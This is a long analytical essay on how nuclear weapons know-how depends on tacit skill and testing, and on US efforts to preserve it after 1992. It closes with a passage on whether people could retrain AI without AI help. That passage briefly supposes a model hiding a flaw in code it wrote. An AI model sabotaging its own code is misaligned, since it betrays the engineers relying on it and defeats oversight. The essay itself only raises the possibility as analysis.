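"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that written knowledge is not enough to build a bomb easily. States that had the right materials and a detailed description of another state's bomb still found it hard to build one. Designers at the American laboratories, who had decades of records and the fastest computers in the world, also said that they relied on judgment they had formed partly by testing and could not write down. The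 paper concludes that if designers trained no successors for long enough, perhaps two generations, a state that wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent much of it, even if it had kept every document.

### States that began with someone else's bomb

The physicists who planned the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos expected the design work to be a small job. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, wrote that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

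The Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the original had taken, although it had a detailed description of the bomb and Stalin gave the work top priority. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who was spying for the Soviets, had handed over the description and a diagram in 1945. Soviet scientists were already working on their own design but decided that a copy would be safer. Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, later wrote that Soviet scientists and engineers still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people to staff the first Soviet weapons design center, he had to explain why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number.

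More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war some of them helped write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they had not taken part in everything the laboratory did. They also found that they could know what a part should be like without knowing how to make it. In 1944 British planners had expected fewer than 400 staff to cover both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone. The team had changed the design twice, so the finished bomb was no longer a copy.

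China got much less help with design. The Soviet Union promised it a prototype bomb in 1957 but never delivered it, and Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapons designers who came to advise them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". US officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a complete, proven design, which the Pakistanis still needed several years to master.

Iraq tried to make up for its lack of expertise by buying specialized equipment from companies in at least seven countries and thoroughly searching the published literature. International inspectors examined the program after the 1991 Gulf War, about fifteen years after it had begun, and found no finished design and a shortage of skilled people. Lack of skill was not the only reason for the slow progress, since an Israeli air raid had destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

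| Country | Start of program to first test | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A diagram and detailed description, but no contact with the designers |
| United Kingdom | 1947–1952 | Los Alamos veterans and a manual written from memory |
| France | 1955–1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955–1964 | Some data that Soviet advisers left behind |

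The times in the table are a poor measure of design skill. Each country also had to make the uranium or plutonium for its bomb, which usually took far more people and money than the design. Priorities differed too, and the British team struggled to get skilled staff released from other government work.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of the record counts against their argument. Every foreign country's first test seems to have worked, whereas Livermore's first tests failed. Three of the four countries that built hydrogen bombs after the United States also moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than it had. Hands-on experience may therefore matter more for a country's first bomb than for its later weapons.

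The history is good evidence that building a bomb takes skilled workers as well as a description of one. It is less clear whose skills were missing. Most of the reported trouble was with practical work such as casting metal and making electrical equipment, and a country with strong industry might already have people who were good at that. Historians had also not been writing about tacit knowledge, so the essay's conclusions about its role are inferences from accounts written for other purposes.

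### Judgment formed by testing

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories between 1989 and 1991. They kept to unclassified matters and asked how designers worked, not what particular weapons contained. The interviewees described designer judgment as a sense of when to trust a computer prediction, which designers develop by comparing predictions with tests.

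Designers use computer programs, which they call codes, to predict how a weapon will behave. At the time of the interviews, a modern code had between 100,000 and a million lines. The physics behind it was mostly well established, but the full equations were too complex to solve, so every code contained approximations. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25 percent of it.

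Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. A test mostly measured the combined result of everything that happened in the explosion, so several different models could fit the data. A model that fitted well might be completely wrong in other circumstances, and designers did not know which ones.

Tests were too expensive to cover every way a weapon might age or vary in manufacture. Designers had to judge which predictions to believe, and several called this an art. According to the interviewees, a newcomer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of the number of experienced designers in the country in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to about seventy. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook covering everything but could not, because the subject was "too dynamic".

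Designers exercised judgment as a group as well as individually. Senior designers with test experience reviewed the work of younger ones, and most proposals failed. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist studying Livermore, that perhaps one idea in twenty reached a full nuclear test. The designer also described seeing men cry over how colleagues had received their proposals.

The factories depended on the designers too. When a part had a nick or a scratch, the plant sent a report to the laboratory, and a designer decided whether the flaw mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote one source admitting that documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication". NNSA had the same problem with Fogbank in the 2000s.

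Most of this testimony is opinion, but one episode can be compared with a test result. In 1958 the United States stopped testing for about three years. Older interviewees remembered that designers came to trust their codes more during the break, especially the younger ones once experienced colleagues had left. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how one kind of aging affected their weapons, which cast doubt on much of the stockpile. The designers had become more confident without becoming more accurate. This is only one episode, recalled about thirty years later, and the codes of the time were crude, but weapons of that era also tolerated errors better than later ones did.

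### Designers' stake in the answer

Designers gave these interviews while politicians were debating whether to ban nuclear tests, and designers who wanted to keep testing had a reason to say that nothing could replace it. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes a two-day meeting soon afterward, in May 1993, at which Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had the laboratory directors, who argued for more tests, debate three physicists who favored a ban.

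MacKenzie and Spinardi knew that weapon designers could have an interest in stressing tacit knowledge, so they also looked for people with the opposite interest. A minority of laboratory staff supported a test ban, but they did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. One of those interviewed was Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who was later one of three opponents of further tests whom O'Leary consulted. Computer specialists at the laboratories might also have had an interest in calling the codes sufficient, but none did, and some explained why the codes were not.

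These checks make it unlikely that designers invented their dependence on judgment for political reasons. The two sides disagreed about how many tests it takes to form good judgment and how long that judgment lasts without testing, and the checks do not settle either question. Spinardi (1998) later wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that people's views on the significance of such knowledge tend to follow their social interests.

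The sociologists also had a stake in the question. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, written for a general audience in 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi said that the late 1990s might be a unique opportunity for disarmament. Designers who wanted to keep testing and sociologists who hoped the weapons would be abolished could therefore agree that the know-how was fragile. Hardly anyone involved, apart from the computer specialists, stood to gain by calling it robust.

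Interviews are good evidence of how designers work, whom they consult and what they have tried and failed to write down, but much weaker evidence of what would happen without tests, because the country was still testing when the interviews took place. MacKenzie and Spinardi also had no comparison group of designers without test experience. Even an honest expert may not know how well a successor could manage without the same training.

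### Uninvention and its limits

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and no new generation of designers learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense".

They gave three reasons not to overstate this. First, everyone would still know that nuclear weapons are possible, which was in doubt before 1945, and that knowledge alone makes governments more willing to pay for an attempt. Second, builders could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and from industries that use explosives. Third, a state that wanted only a crude weapon might not need most of the know-how the designers described, which came from careers spent on highly refined weapons with little margin for error.

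The claim is therefore more convincing for a state that wants to rebuild its old warheads than for one that would accept any working bomb. It also provides no basis for estimating how long either state would need.

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought deliberate uninvention was a distant prospect but accidental uninvention was quite plausible. A state could keep its weapons while gradually losing the people who understand them, and it might not notice. In 1993, Los Alamos brought together 22 of its leading current and retired staff to discuss the laboratory's future. One of them said there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially weapons they had designed. If that is right, accidental uninvention could look much like the break in testing after 1958, when many staff were confident but had no test results to check their judgment against.

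### Training and confidence after the last test

The designers' fears could soon be checked, at least in part, because the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes laboratory staff who had fallen back on simulated testing and were trying to train newcomers to look after devices they could not test. The work had shrunk in one respect, to the point that choosing a new glue for an aging weapon could alarm a design team. But it now also included making sense of test data that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s.

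The fullest account of the period is *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) by Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos, starting in 1997. The title comes from a senior engineer who used to say those words while pointing at a map of Nevada, where the laboratories held their tests.

A nuclear test could take several years and involve hundreds of people, including physicists, machinists, drillers and crane operators, and McNamara doubts that anyone ever understood the whole operation. Tests also trained new staff, who joined one part of the operation and took on more responsibility with each test. This apprenticeship ended when testing stopped. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left.

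Tests had established both whether a weapon worked and who counted as an expert. They had never proved a weapon statistically reliable, because nobody could afford to test one design many times. Military planners trusted the weapons largely because they trusted designers with a long record of devices that worked. "Now who certifies the experts?" a senior designer asked McNamara, pointing out that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, while weapon designers had only their tests.

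In the late 1990s, senior designers at Los Alamos set up a two-year course for new designers. McNamara sat in on classes in 1999 and found that the lecturers mixed technical lessons with stories about embarrassing failures and ideas that had worked when colleagues said they wouldn't. A young physicist on the course said he was "learning the lore". McNamara thought the stories also mattered because they let newcomers see themselves as successors to the people who had tested weapons.

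Some of Gusterson's interviewees at Livermore were less enthusiastic about maintaining old weapons, and one compared it to "polishing turds". McNamara found little of this boredom at Los Alamos. This may reflect a real difference between the laboratories, but people who have just joined a demanding course are also unlikely to call the work dull.

McNamara was more doubtful about archives, arguing that the people preparing a test understood a document because they were using it, and that much of that understanding disappeared when the work ended. One retiree spent an afternoon adding notes to data from a 1980s test, because a reader without test experience would not know what could have distorted the measurements. "This is all in my head," the retiree said. By 2000 the average age of technical staff in the division that had measured the tests was 49. The laboratories never committed to preserving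 knowledge across the whole institution, mostly because their staff were busy maintaining weapons.

McNamara nevertheless thought that MacKenzie and Spinardi had underestimated how well the weapons community could survive. Nearly fifteen years after the last test, many of the most experienced designers had gone, but new staff were still joining and nobody had openly challenged the credibility of American weapons. McNamara attributed this to the government's continued demand for nuclear weapons, which gave newcomers a reason to learn.

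This shows that an institution can outlast its main way of training people, but not that the new staff's judgment was as good as the old staff's, since nobody had tested it. The lack of open challenges is evidence that people were confident, but confidence had also been high before the bad news that followed the earlier break in testing. Fifteen years was also much less than two generations, and many people with test experience were still there to teach the course.

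### Know-how that changes

Benjamin Sims, writing from inside Los Alamos in 2007, replied to the uninvention argument. MacKenzie and Spinardi had written mainly about designers, but Sims described know-how as spread across many specialties and as including the ability to negotiate between them. For example, resolving the reports on scratched parts took both a machinist, who could see the scratch, and a designer, who could judge whether it mattered. Each had to know what information the other needed.

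Sims also argued that know-how changes as well as dying out. Stockpile surveillance, or checking stored weapons for signs of aging, became its own specialty. Foreign Policy In Focus reports a similar observation by the anthropologist Joseph Masco, who says that weapons scientists have become "gerontologists". One insider told critics that the laboratories knew how to design new weapons but not how to certify old ones as they aged.

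This is a gap in the uninvention argument and a problem for the economists' equations, which represent experience as a single stock that grows or shrinks. A laboratory can get better at one thing while getting worse at another, and a count of experienced designers would show only the decline.

However, the new specialty does not replace the old one. Surveillance engineers may notice that a part has changed, but someone still has to judge whether the weapon will work, and designers said they had learned to do that from tests. As more people look for changes, the shrinking number of designers may have more questions to answer.

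Sims agreed that uninvention could happen. If know-how lies partly in how specialists in different fields work together, a program could lose it while every specialty still had staff, because people might no longer know whom to ask or how far to trust the answer. A manager who checked only that each position was filled would miss the loss.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Long before this debate, Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment, whose result seems to contradict the uninvention argument. Starting in 1964, the lab asked new physics PhDs without weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from published sources. The name refers to the worry that an unknown number of countries would follow the first few nuclear powers. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified government documents, has published much of what is known about the experiment.

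David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Livermore had planned for one year, but the project took about three. The physicists could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. They had to communicate with their supervising committee in writing, because a facial expression might have given something away. Livermore was trying to prevent the kind of hint that had helped Collins's laser builders when they visited a working laboratory.

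Dobson and Selden finished a draft report in December 1966, and their design underwent a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They then spent months briefing government agencies without knowing whether the design would have worked. After the final briefing, James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

The experiment showed that capable physicists could produce a credible weapon design on paper. Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment did not test whether they could obtain the material, make the parts or get them to work together. Soviet and British engineers had had great difficulty with these steps, and the experimenters assumed that their imaginary country had the laboratories and factories it needed.

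The experimenters may also have had help that a real country would lack. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), a popular account, they described the trials they wanted in writing, and weapon designers they never met calculated the results. If so, they were learning from other people's test experience. Livermore could also say that the design was credible because the lab employed designers who had compared many predictions with tests. After an uninvention, nobody with that experience would be there to examine a design, and a country might have to explode its weapon to find out whether it worked.

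The experiment left out both the material and the know-how needed to work with it, so it can't establish Nautilus's conclusion that countries were held back by a lack of access to material rather than a lack of scientific know-how. Frank did not think that just any three physicists would have succeeded, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He told his audiences that most technical people would think that understanding is much harder to pass on than a set of stolen blueprints.

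Still, the result counts strongly against the view that a state would have to rediscover how to design a simple bomb. It fits better with the qualified version of uninvention. The experimenters knew that a bomb was possible, which Dobson considered their big advantage over the wartime physicists, and they were free to choose a basic design. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Nobody asked them to reproduce an existing warhead or judge whether an old one still worked, as stockpile stewardship requires.

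### Losing know-how on purpose

NNSA treats the loss of know-how as a failure to be prevented, but advocates of disarmament can see it as a gain. Ritchie lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make nuclear disarmament harder to reverse, along with new forms of governance and a change in how people talk about the weapons.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that lost skill could help even if a state can eventually relearn everything. Rebuilding would take time and effort, so other governments would have a better chance of noticing before the first weapon was ready. They do not think lost skill would be enough without strict control of weapons materials and a change in what governments want.

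People who want weapons design know-how to fade may object to efforts to preserve it. In 1998, engineers at Sandia planned to flight-test a bomb guidance system. Managers called it an exercise to keep designers' skills sharp, while critics saw an attempt to get around limits on weapons design. Both descriptions could have been accurate, because designers practice by working on designs. The laboratory canceled the project.

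Some plans for abolishing nuclear weapons depend on preserving the know-how to build them. Under "virtual deterrence", states would give up their weapons but deter one another with their ability to rebuild them. Christopher Ford, a former US official quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, warned that nuclear weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". A state that relied on virtual deterrence would probably have to keep training weapon designers after disarming, which would give its rivals reason to doubt that it had given up the weapons for good.

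## Assessments of the US effort to keep weapons expertise without testing

While the United States was still testing nuclear weapons, designers told sociologists that they had developed their judgment through the tests. The country has now gone more than thirty years without one. In that time, the managers of stockpile stewardship have tried to preserve expertise, and several outside groups have assessed how well they are doing.

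### An aging workforce

The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission after its chairman, retired admiral H. G. Chiles, gave Congress a detailed account of the remaining weapons workforce. Its members toured the laboratories and plants, held about 75 focus groups with over 1,000 staff, and sent out 10,700 questionnaires, just over half of which came back.

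The eight weapons sites had cut their workforce by about 23 percent since 1993, mostly by hiring very few people and encouraging older staff to retire early. Y-12, which had routinely made Fogbank until 1989, hired 60 people for weapons work between 1993 and 1996, while more than 1,200 left. Over a third of the weapons workforce was older than 50, compared with about a fifth of American scientists and engineers. More than 60 percent of the nuclear designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65.

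People in the program widely agreed that a new designer needed to work with experienced ones for at least five years before working independently. The timing of hiring therefore mattered more than the number of designers, because a laboratory that waited for its senior designers to retire before hiring replacements would have nobody to train them.

The commission did not call this a crisis. Funding had steadied and hiring had resumed, but the commission found no comprehensive plan for replacing the people about to leave. Congress had asked for advice on recruiting and retention, so the commissioners were bound to find problems with both. The age figures are the strongest part of the report because they don't depend on anyone's opinion.

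### Simulation and laboratory experiments

Stewardship relies most on computer simulation. A team builds a model that reproduces the results of a warhead's past nuclear and non-nuclear tests, then uses it to predict what will happen as parts age or new materials replace old ones. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), written by a committee of outside experts, the laboratories also gained large experimental machines after testing stopped. These include the National Ignition Facility at Livermore and a machine at Los Alamos that takes X-ray images of mock weapon components as they detonate, with another metal in place of plutonium.

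This work turns some designer judgment into explicit knowledge. If a code can calculate something that designers used to estimate, their successors no longer need to be skilled at estimating it. But a model fitted to old tests will match those tests even if its physics is wrong, so knowing when to distrust it still takes judgment. The committee also thought that the new machines and computers together did not exercise all the skills needed to design and engineer a nuclear package.

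Experiments do exercise judgment, because a designer can make a prediction and then find out whether it was right, but they can take years. In its magazine, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes an X-ray test of mock components that began in 2017 and took eight years to carry out. The magazine presented this test as unusually troublesome, so most experiments probably take less time. In September 2025 the laboratory made a time-lapse movie of plutonium responding to an experiment at its proton accelerator, the first of its kind there since 2007. One of the lead scientists had been working toward it since 2016. A designer who waits years for each answer will get far fewer of them in a career than one who worked when the country was testing.

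### Life extension programs as practice

Life extension gives people real hardware to work on. Engineers have to replace worn-out or obsolete parts, convince plant staff that the new ones can be made there, and show that the weapon still meets its requirements.

Life-extension programs give Sandia's engineers the most design practice. They design the parts outside the nuclear package and can still test them under a test ban, including on flights with a mock package. Physicists at Los Alamos and Livermore get much less practice. The National Academies committee found that the W76 and B61 programs largely rebuilt the original nuclear designs, with some changes of material where necessary. Even Sandia's designers had to fit everything to an existing package that would not change, which left less room for invention than a new weapon would.

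The Chiles Commission noticed a different problem among technicians. Warhead parts fail at very different rates, so refurbishment may require a particular technique only at long intervals. Life extension work maintains the skills needed for the current job, while the others lapse.

### Courses, archives and retirees

Los Alamos started a course for new designers in October 1996, probably the one McNamara attended. Two years later Sandia began a two-year program for twelve new employees. The Chiles Commission found that nobody had critically assessed either curriculum or decided how to tell whether it worked. Because nuclear tests could no longer show whether the training worked, the commission urged the laboratories to find another way to judge both the training and the designers' competence.

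A course can teach physics, the history of old designs and other people's mistakes, but it can't replace the experience of staking one's own reputation on a prediction and being wrong. For half a century most training had happened on the job, and the commission worried that the laboratories no longer had enough experienced staff with time to teach all the recruits they would soon need.

The commission also could not tell whether the effort to archive data on existing weapons had the money, priority or people to finish. Staff were collecting the data while the people who had produced it were still around to explain it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, had already made a recommendation on preserving access to weapons expertise in December 1993. The Department of Energy's chronology, *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise*, dates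 the department's plan for carrying out the recommendation to February 1996. The board closed the matter in April 1999, eight weeks after the commission had told Congress about the gaps.

Recorded interviews with retirees can save some relational knowledge missing from the files, as Rocketdyne's interviews about the F-1 probably did, but they can't transfer a skill.

Retirees are more useful in person, because they can watch someone work and point out mistakes. The commission wanted them to help with training and reviews. It also proposed a small reserve of former weapons workers, modeled on the military reserves. It had found that no site had a plan for recalling trained people who had moved to other jobs, even within the same site. Such a reserve can preserve any skill that people still practice somewhere, but it can't preserve test experience for long, because nobody new has gained any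 since 1992.

### AI in the archives

Los Alamos holds about eighty years of weapons documents and many of the production records from Rocky Flats. It recently launched an AI tool called Terrier to search them. The team that built it began by interviewing weapons experts and charting how the main concepts in the field connect, so that software could index documents by subject. Older scanning software misread many of the pages. Tiffany Clendenin, who manages the program, said that having people do the cataloguing would be better but would take a person something like 2,000 years.

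Over the past two years, the team has used better scanning software and large language models that summarize documents and pick out keywords. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, researchers can now search more than two million documents through a chatbot that answers with results from the documents instead of a general reply.

Terrier can do part of the job that NASA gave its Apollo veterans, which was to point younger engineers to the files worth finding. It can't find anything that nobody recorded, such as the Fogbank impurity. Jennifer Roos, the technical lead, said that extracting concepts from documents was much quicker than interviewing experts and mapping what they knew. Experts can still review the results, but an interview may bring out something that is in no document, which a language model would miss.

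The laboratory has commented mostly indirectly on relying on these tools. Roos observed that "most of the people who created that information are no longer here". Their absence is the reason for building Terrier, but it also makes caution necessary, since fewer people can tell when a result is misleading. Jason Kritter, who runs the division responsible for the archives, wrote that some lessons "can't be found in manuals or databases" and have to come from mentors.

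Los Alamos has been running OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer since about early 2025. Weapons work is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much designers depend on the models.

In FedScoop's *Nuclear agency's top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts*, NNSA's chief information officer, James Wolff, says that AI makes the work better and faster, so the agency can probably support its mission with fewer people. Wolff manages information technology, so this is not evidence that anyone plans to replace weapon designers. FedScoop also reports on an AI system for emergency operations that, according to the Energy Department, did the work of a large team of developers. That saves money, but those developers would also have understood the system.

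### Review by a rival laboratory

Los Alamos and Livermore use different codes and different models of how plutonium behaves. If their teams study the same warhead and get similar answers, both laboratories tend to trust the result; if not, they try to find out why. Since about 2008, each director has been able to ask a team from the other laboratory to independently assess the weapons the director is responsible for. The National Academies committee estimated that Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each take part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, about half of them with outsiders.

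Some of the outsiders have made useful contributions. A British reviewer who had not worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error in part of a safety system that Sandia's own reviewers had missed, and the Air Force made changes as a result. Los Alamos and Livermore had long disagreed about how plutonium ages until someone with a background in nuclear fuel, but not weapons, suggested a method that both laboratories adopted.

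Review helps make tacit knowledge explicit because designers have to explain their work to people who don't share their habits. The committee thought the main benefit might come earlier, when designers preparing for a review recalculate everything and notice their own mistakes. Younger staff also see how people at another laboratory think.

The committee judged the laboratories' peer review "healthy and robust". It looked for cases where review had failed to find a problem and found no clear ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if every reviewer had missed a flaw in a nuclear package, it would probably still be there and nobody would have reported it to the committee. The error at Sandia was arguably a failure of internal review, although it happened to turn out well.

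Two laboratories can also be wrong together, since both check their models against tests that ended in 1992. And reviewers don't see everything that happens in a factory. In 1996 and 1997, independent teams went through the W76 in depth, including its design, test history and surveillance records, to work out which parts needed replacing. The Fogbank impurity came to light about ten years later, when new batches failed. (The laboratories did not repeat this kind of double review, which people found cumbersome.)

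The assessments differ on how close the laboratories should be. In 1999 the Chiles Commission complained that the laboratories still had difficulty sharing weapons information. By 2015 some observers worried that shared codes and staff moving between laboratories would make the two teams think alike. A reviewer needs to know the other laboratory's weapons well but have a different way of studying them, and pressure to cut duplication makes that harder.

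### Design exercises

During the Cold War the laboratories often competed to design a weapon, and sometimes built a prototype. The National Academies committee found that the laboratories had held no full competition since 1992, meaning one that covered every step from the first idea to an engineering prototype, but not a nuclear explosion.

The Reliable Replacement Warhead was a design study in the 2000s. Two teams, each made up of a physics laboratory and its branch of Sandia, competed to design a warhead that would be safer, more secure, easier to manufacture from available materials, and possible to certify without a nuclear test. The committee thought that the designs were innovative and that the work had motivated the designers, but it thought less well of how NNSA ran the competition. The teams had to criticize each other's designs in a large meeting with defense officials before they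 had been able to settle technical points among themselves, and the resentment had not faded by 2015.

Congress canceled the program before anyone had engineered or built either design. The designers had practiced devising a weapon and defending their design, which life-extension work rarely lets them do, but they never learned whether a plant could make it. Senior staff at both physics laboratories told the committee that paper studies were not enough to maintain designers' skills. They had an interest in saying so, since their laboratories would get the extra work, but the Fogbank and F-1 cases also suggest that much know-how becomes apparent only when someone tries to make the product.

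The committee recommended a series of competitions in which teams would design and build a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion, on the clear understanding that it would never enter the stockpile. In late 2015 Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, which is supposed to keep NNSA's staff practiced in every step from conceiving a weapon to producing one, and to pass skills to younger staff. How much such exercises help depends on how far they go. A study maintains skills in analysis and imagination, and a prototype adds engineering and manufacturing, but neither shows whether the nuclear package would work.

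Scheber and Harvey wrote in a 2015 report that reviewers had repeatedly found US readiness to design and produce new warheads deficient over two decades. NNSA has since begun work on the W93, a new submarine warhead, so designers have more to do now than they did then. NNSA plans to base the warhead's nuclear parts on previously tested US designs, which is sensible for the weapon but gives designers less practice with designs that differ greatly from tested ones.

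### Federal overseers and laboratory staff

Recent reports of staff losses at NNSA concern its federal employees, who don't design or build warheads. They write requirements, manage contracts and oversee about 70,000 contractor staff, who do nearly all the technical work at the laboratories and plants. According to an October 2026 GAO audit reported by Defense Daily, the federal workforce fell almost 12 percent, from 1,991 in the first quarter of fiscal year 2025 to 1,755 in the second quarter of fiscal year 2026. That leaves about one federal employee for every 40 contractor staff.

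GAO attributed the fall to very limited hiring and to departures, mostly voluntary retirements and resignations. NNSA had also halted its workforce planning following presidential directives. *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired* (Flatoff, 2025) reported that the administration fired some 300 NNSA employees in February 2025 and then rushed to rehire many of them.

NNSA was already short of staff. An internal study from 2020, cited by Government Executive (2024), estimated that the agency would need 684 more employees by fiscal year 2026, an increase of 41 percent. That would bring its workforce to about 2,350, some 600 more than it had in early 2026. In April 2026 its administrator, Brandon Williams, planned to hire about 100 people, according to *NNSA Williams* (Salem, 2026). The agency's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise spending on weapons by 35 percent and on federal salaries by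 10 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

How much the staff reductions matter for expertise is disputed. In USA Today's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*, an NNSA spokesperson calls them "manageable", while Marvin Adams, who ran the agency's weapons programs until January 2025, worries that they will delay warheads. The GAO figures cover federal overseers rather than weapon designers, so they don't measure lost design skill. They are a better guide to the risk of repeating the problems with Fogbank, when federal managers let the plant run late and moved the money for practice elsewhere. The occupations that shrank included nuclear engineers and contract specialists.

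The more telling audit of the laboratories and plants came out in July 2026. In 2024 NNSA had ranked 46 investments it wanted to make in science and engineering facilities over the next twenty years. It had also collected rough estimates of the staff these would need, but GAO found that it had never fully analyzed the estimates and had no plans to. Officials said they had been working to a deadline for the facilities. NNSA has since promised the analysis by the end of 2027. The Chiles Commission asked in 1999 for a long-term plan to replace the technical workforce, and the agency is still working on a version of it.

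### Can simulation replace testing?

In 2015 Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said that the laboratory directors now understood how nuclear weapons work much better than people had during the testing era. There is good evidence for this. The laboratories have better data on plutonium and have settled some long-standing disagreements about it. The National Academies committee also thought that nuclear tests, which showed only roughly whether a whole design worked, would have found few, if any, of the problems that peer review had caught.

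Skeptics have answered that scientists can understand a weapon without being able to vouch for it. At a 2001 U.S. House hearing, one speaker argued that confidence in the weapons was getting harder to maintain when the country could neither build new ones nor fully test old ones. Their best evidence is the testimony of designers and the testing pause after 1958, when confidence in the codes grew but their accuracy did not. They can also point to the committee's 2015 forecast that in "the next decade or so", a decade that has now passed, the laboratories would have no scientists or engineers left with hands-on experience of design or testing.

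Defenders of simulation can reply that today's codes are far better than those of 1958, and that the laboratories now try to catch one another's mistakes. They can add that many of the problems people blame on the end of testing have other causes. The Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) was very critical of the program, but its complaints were about decaying production plants, poor morale, personnel problems and missed milestones, none of which a nuclear test would have fixed.

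Some of this disagreement disappears when the skills are considered separately. Knowledge of weapons physics has almost certainly improved. The ability to design a new nuclear package and get it built has been little used since 1992 and has probably declined. The ability to assess an old warhead falls somewhere in between, and the task gets harder as more parts change and the warhead becomes less like the one that designers tested. Designing and building can also be separated from testing. The National Academies committee was deeply worried about design skill, and its remedy was to build prototypes without exploding them. The evidence seems to me to support that approach.

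The question of whether to resume testing came up again in October 2025, when President Trump announced an order to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. A single explosion would do less for expertise than either side tends to assume, because it would let a few designers compare one prediction with one result, while their predecessors had made many such comparisons. The skills needed to conduct a test also fade without use, so the first new test would require rebuilding them. Many were already in short supply in 1999, when the Chiles Commission cited supervising the placement of a test device as an example of an engineering job that takes years to master.

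### Measuring success without the final test

The National Academies describe a nuclear test as "in some sense the ultimate" peer review. Without testing, managers can count recruits, reviews and experiments, and check that computer codes still reproduce the results of old tests. The laboratory directors also report each year on the condition of the weapons. These measures are useful, but they mostly track effort, consistency and confidence. A program could do well on all of them while its designers were slowly losing their judgment.

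Experts had to rely on judgment even when the United States tested nuclear weapons. According to the Chiles Commission, the country only once tried to test a ballistic missile system under operational conditions from launch to nuclear explosion, when a submarine fired a missile in the Pacific in May 1962. For other missile systems, experts had to judge from less complete tests whether everything would work in service. But a test could show an expert's colleagues that the expert was wrong, and the current program has few ways to do that for the nuclear package.

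One partial substitute for testing would be to give new designers the details of an old test and ask them to predict the outcome before showing them the result. This would measure judgment fairly directly and give the laboratories some of the evidence about their training that the Chiles Commission found missing. But earlier staff adjusted the codes to fit many of these tests, so a trainee could do well just by trusting the code. The old tests also involved weapons that were new at the time, while the hardest questions today are about weapons that have been in storage for decades and contain parts never tested in a nuclear explosion.

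## Evidence on whether people could rebuild AI without AI

AI developers can still train a model and see how well it works, whereas weapon designers lost their equivalent final test in 1992. But AI developers may be losing practice at the work itself, since AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that AI writes about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, its programming tool. That figure covers one product and doesn't show who decides what the code should do, so it gives only a rough idea of how much Anthropic's staff could do without AI.

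Rebuilding AI without AI means training a capable AI system again, with people doing the work that AI systems now do. The engineers who trained the early large language models did that work without capable AI to help them. Most of them are still of working age, unlike the people who built the Saturn V. Nobody knows how advanced a model people could produce today without AI, how long they would need, or how many people would know how to do it.

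Whether people could rebuild AI without AI depends partly on why they had to. If a cyberattack or court order made a laboratory's models unavailable, engineers could still use all the programs those models had written. Rebuilding would be harder if people found that they could not trust the models, because a model might have hidden a flaw in those programs, and engineers would have to check or rewrite all the code. No laboratory seems to have published an attempt at rebuilding in either case, so the evidence on people's skills after automation comes from other kinds of work.

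### An accounting firm that dropped its software

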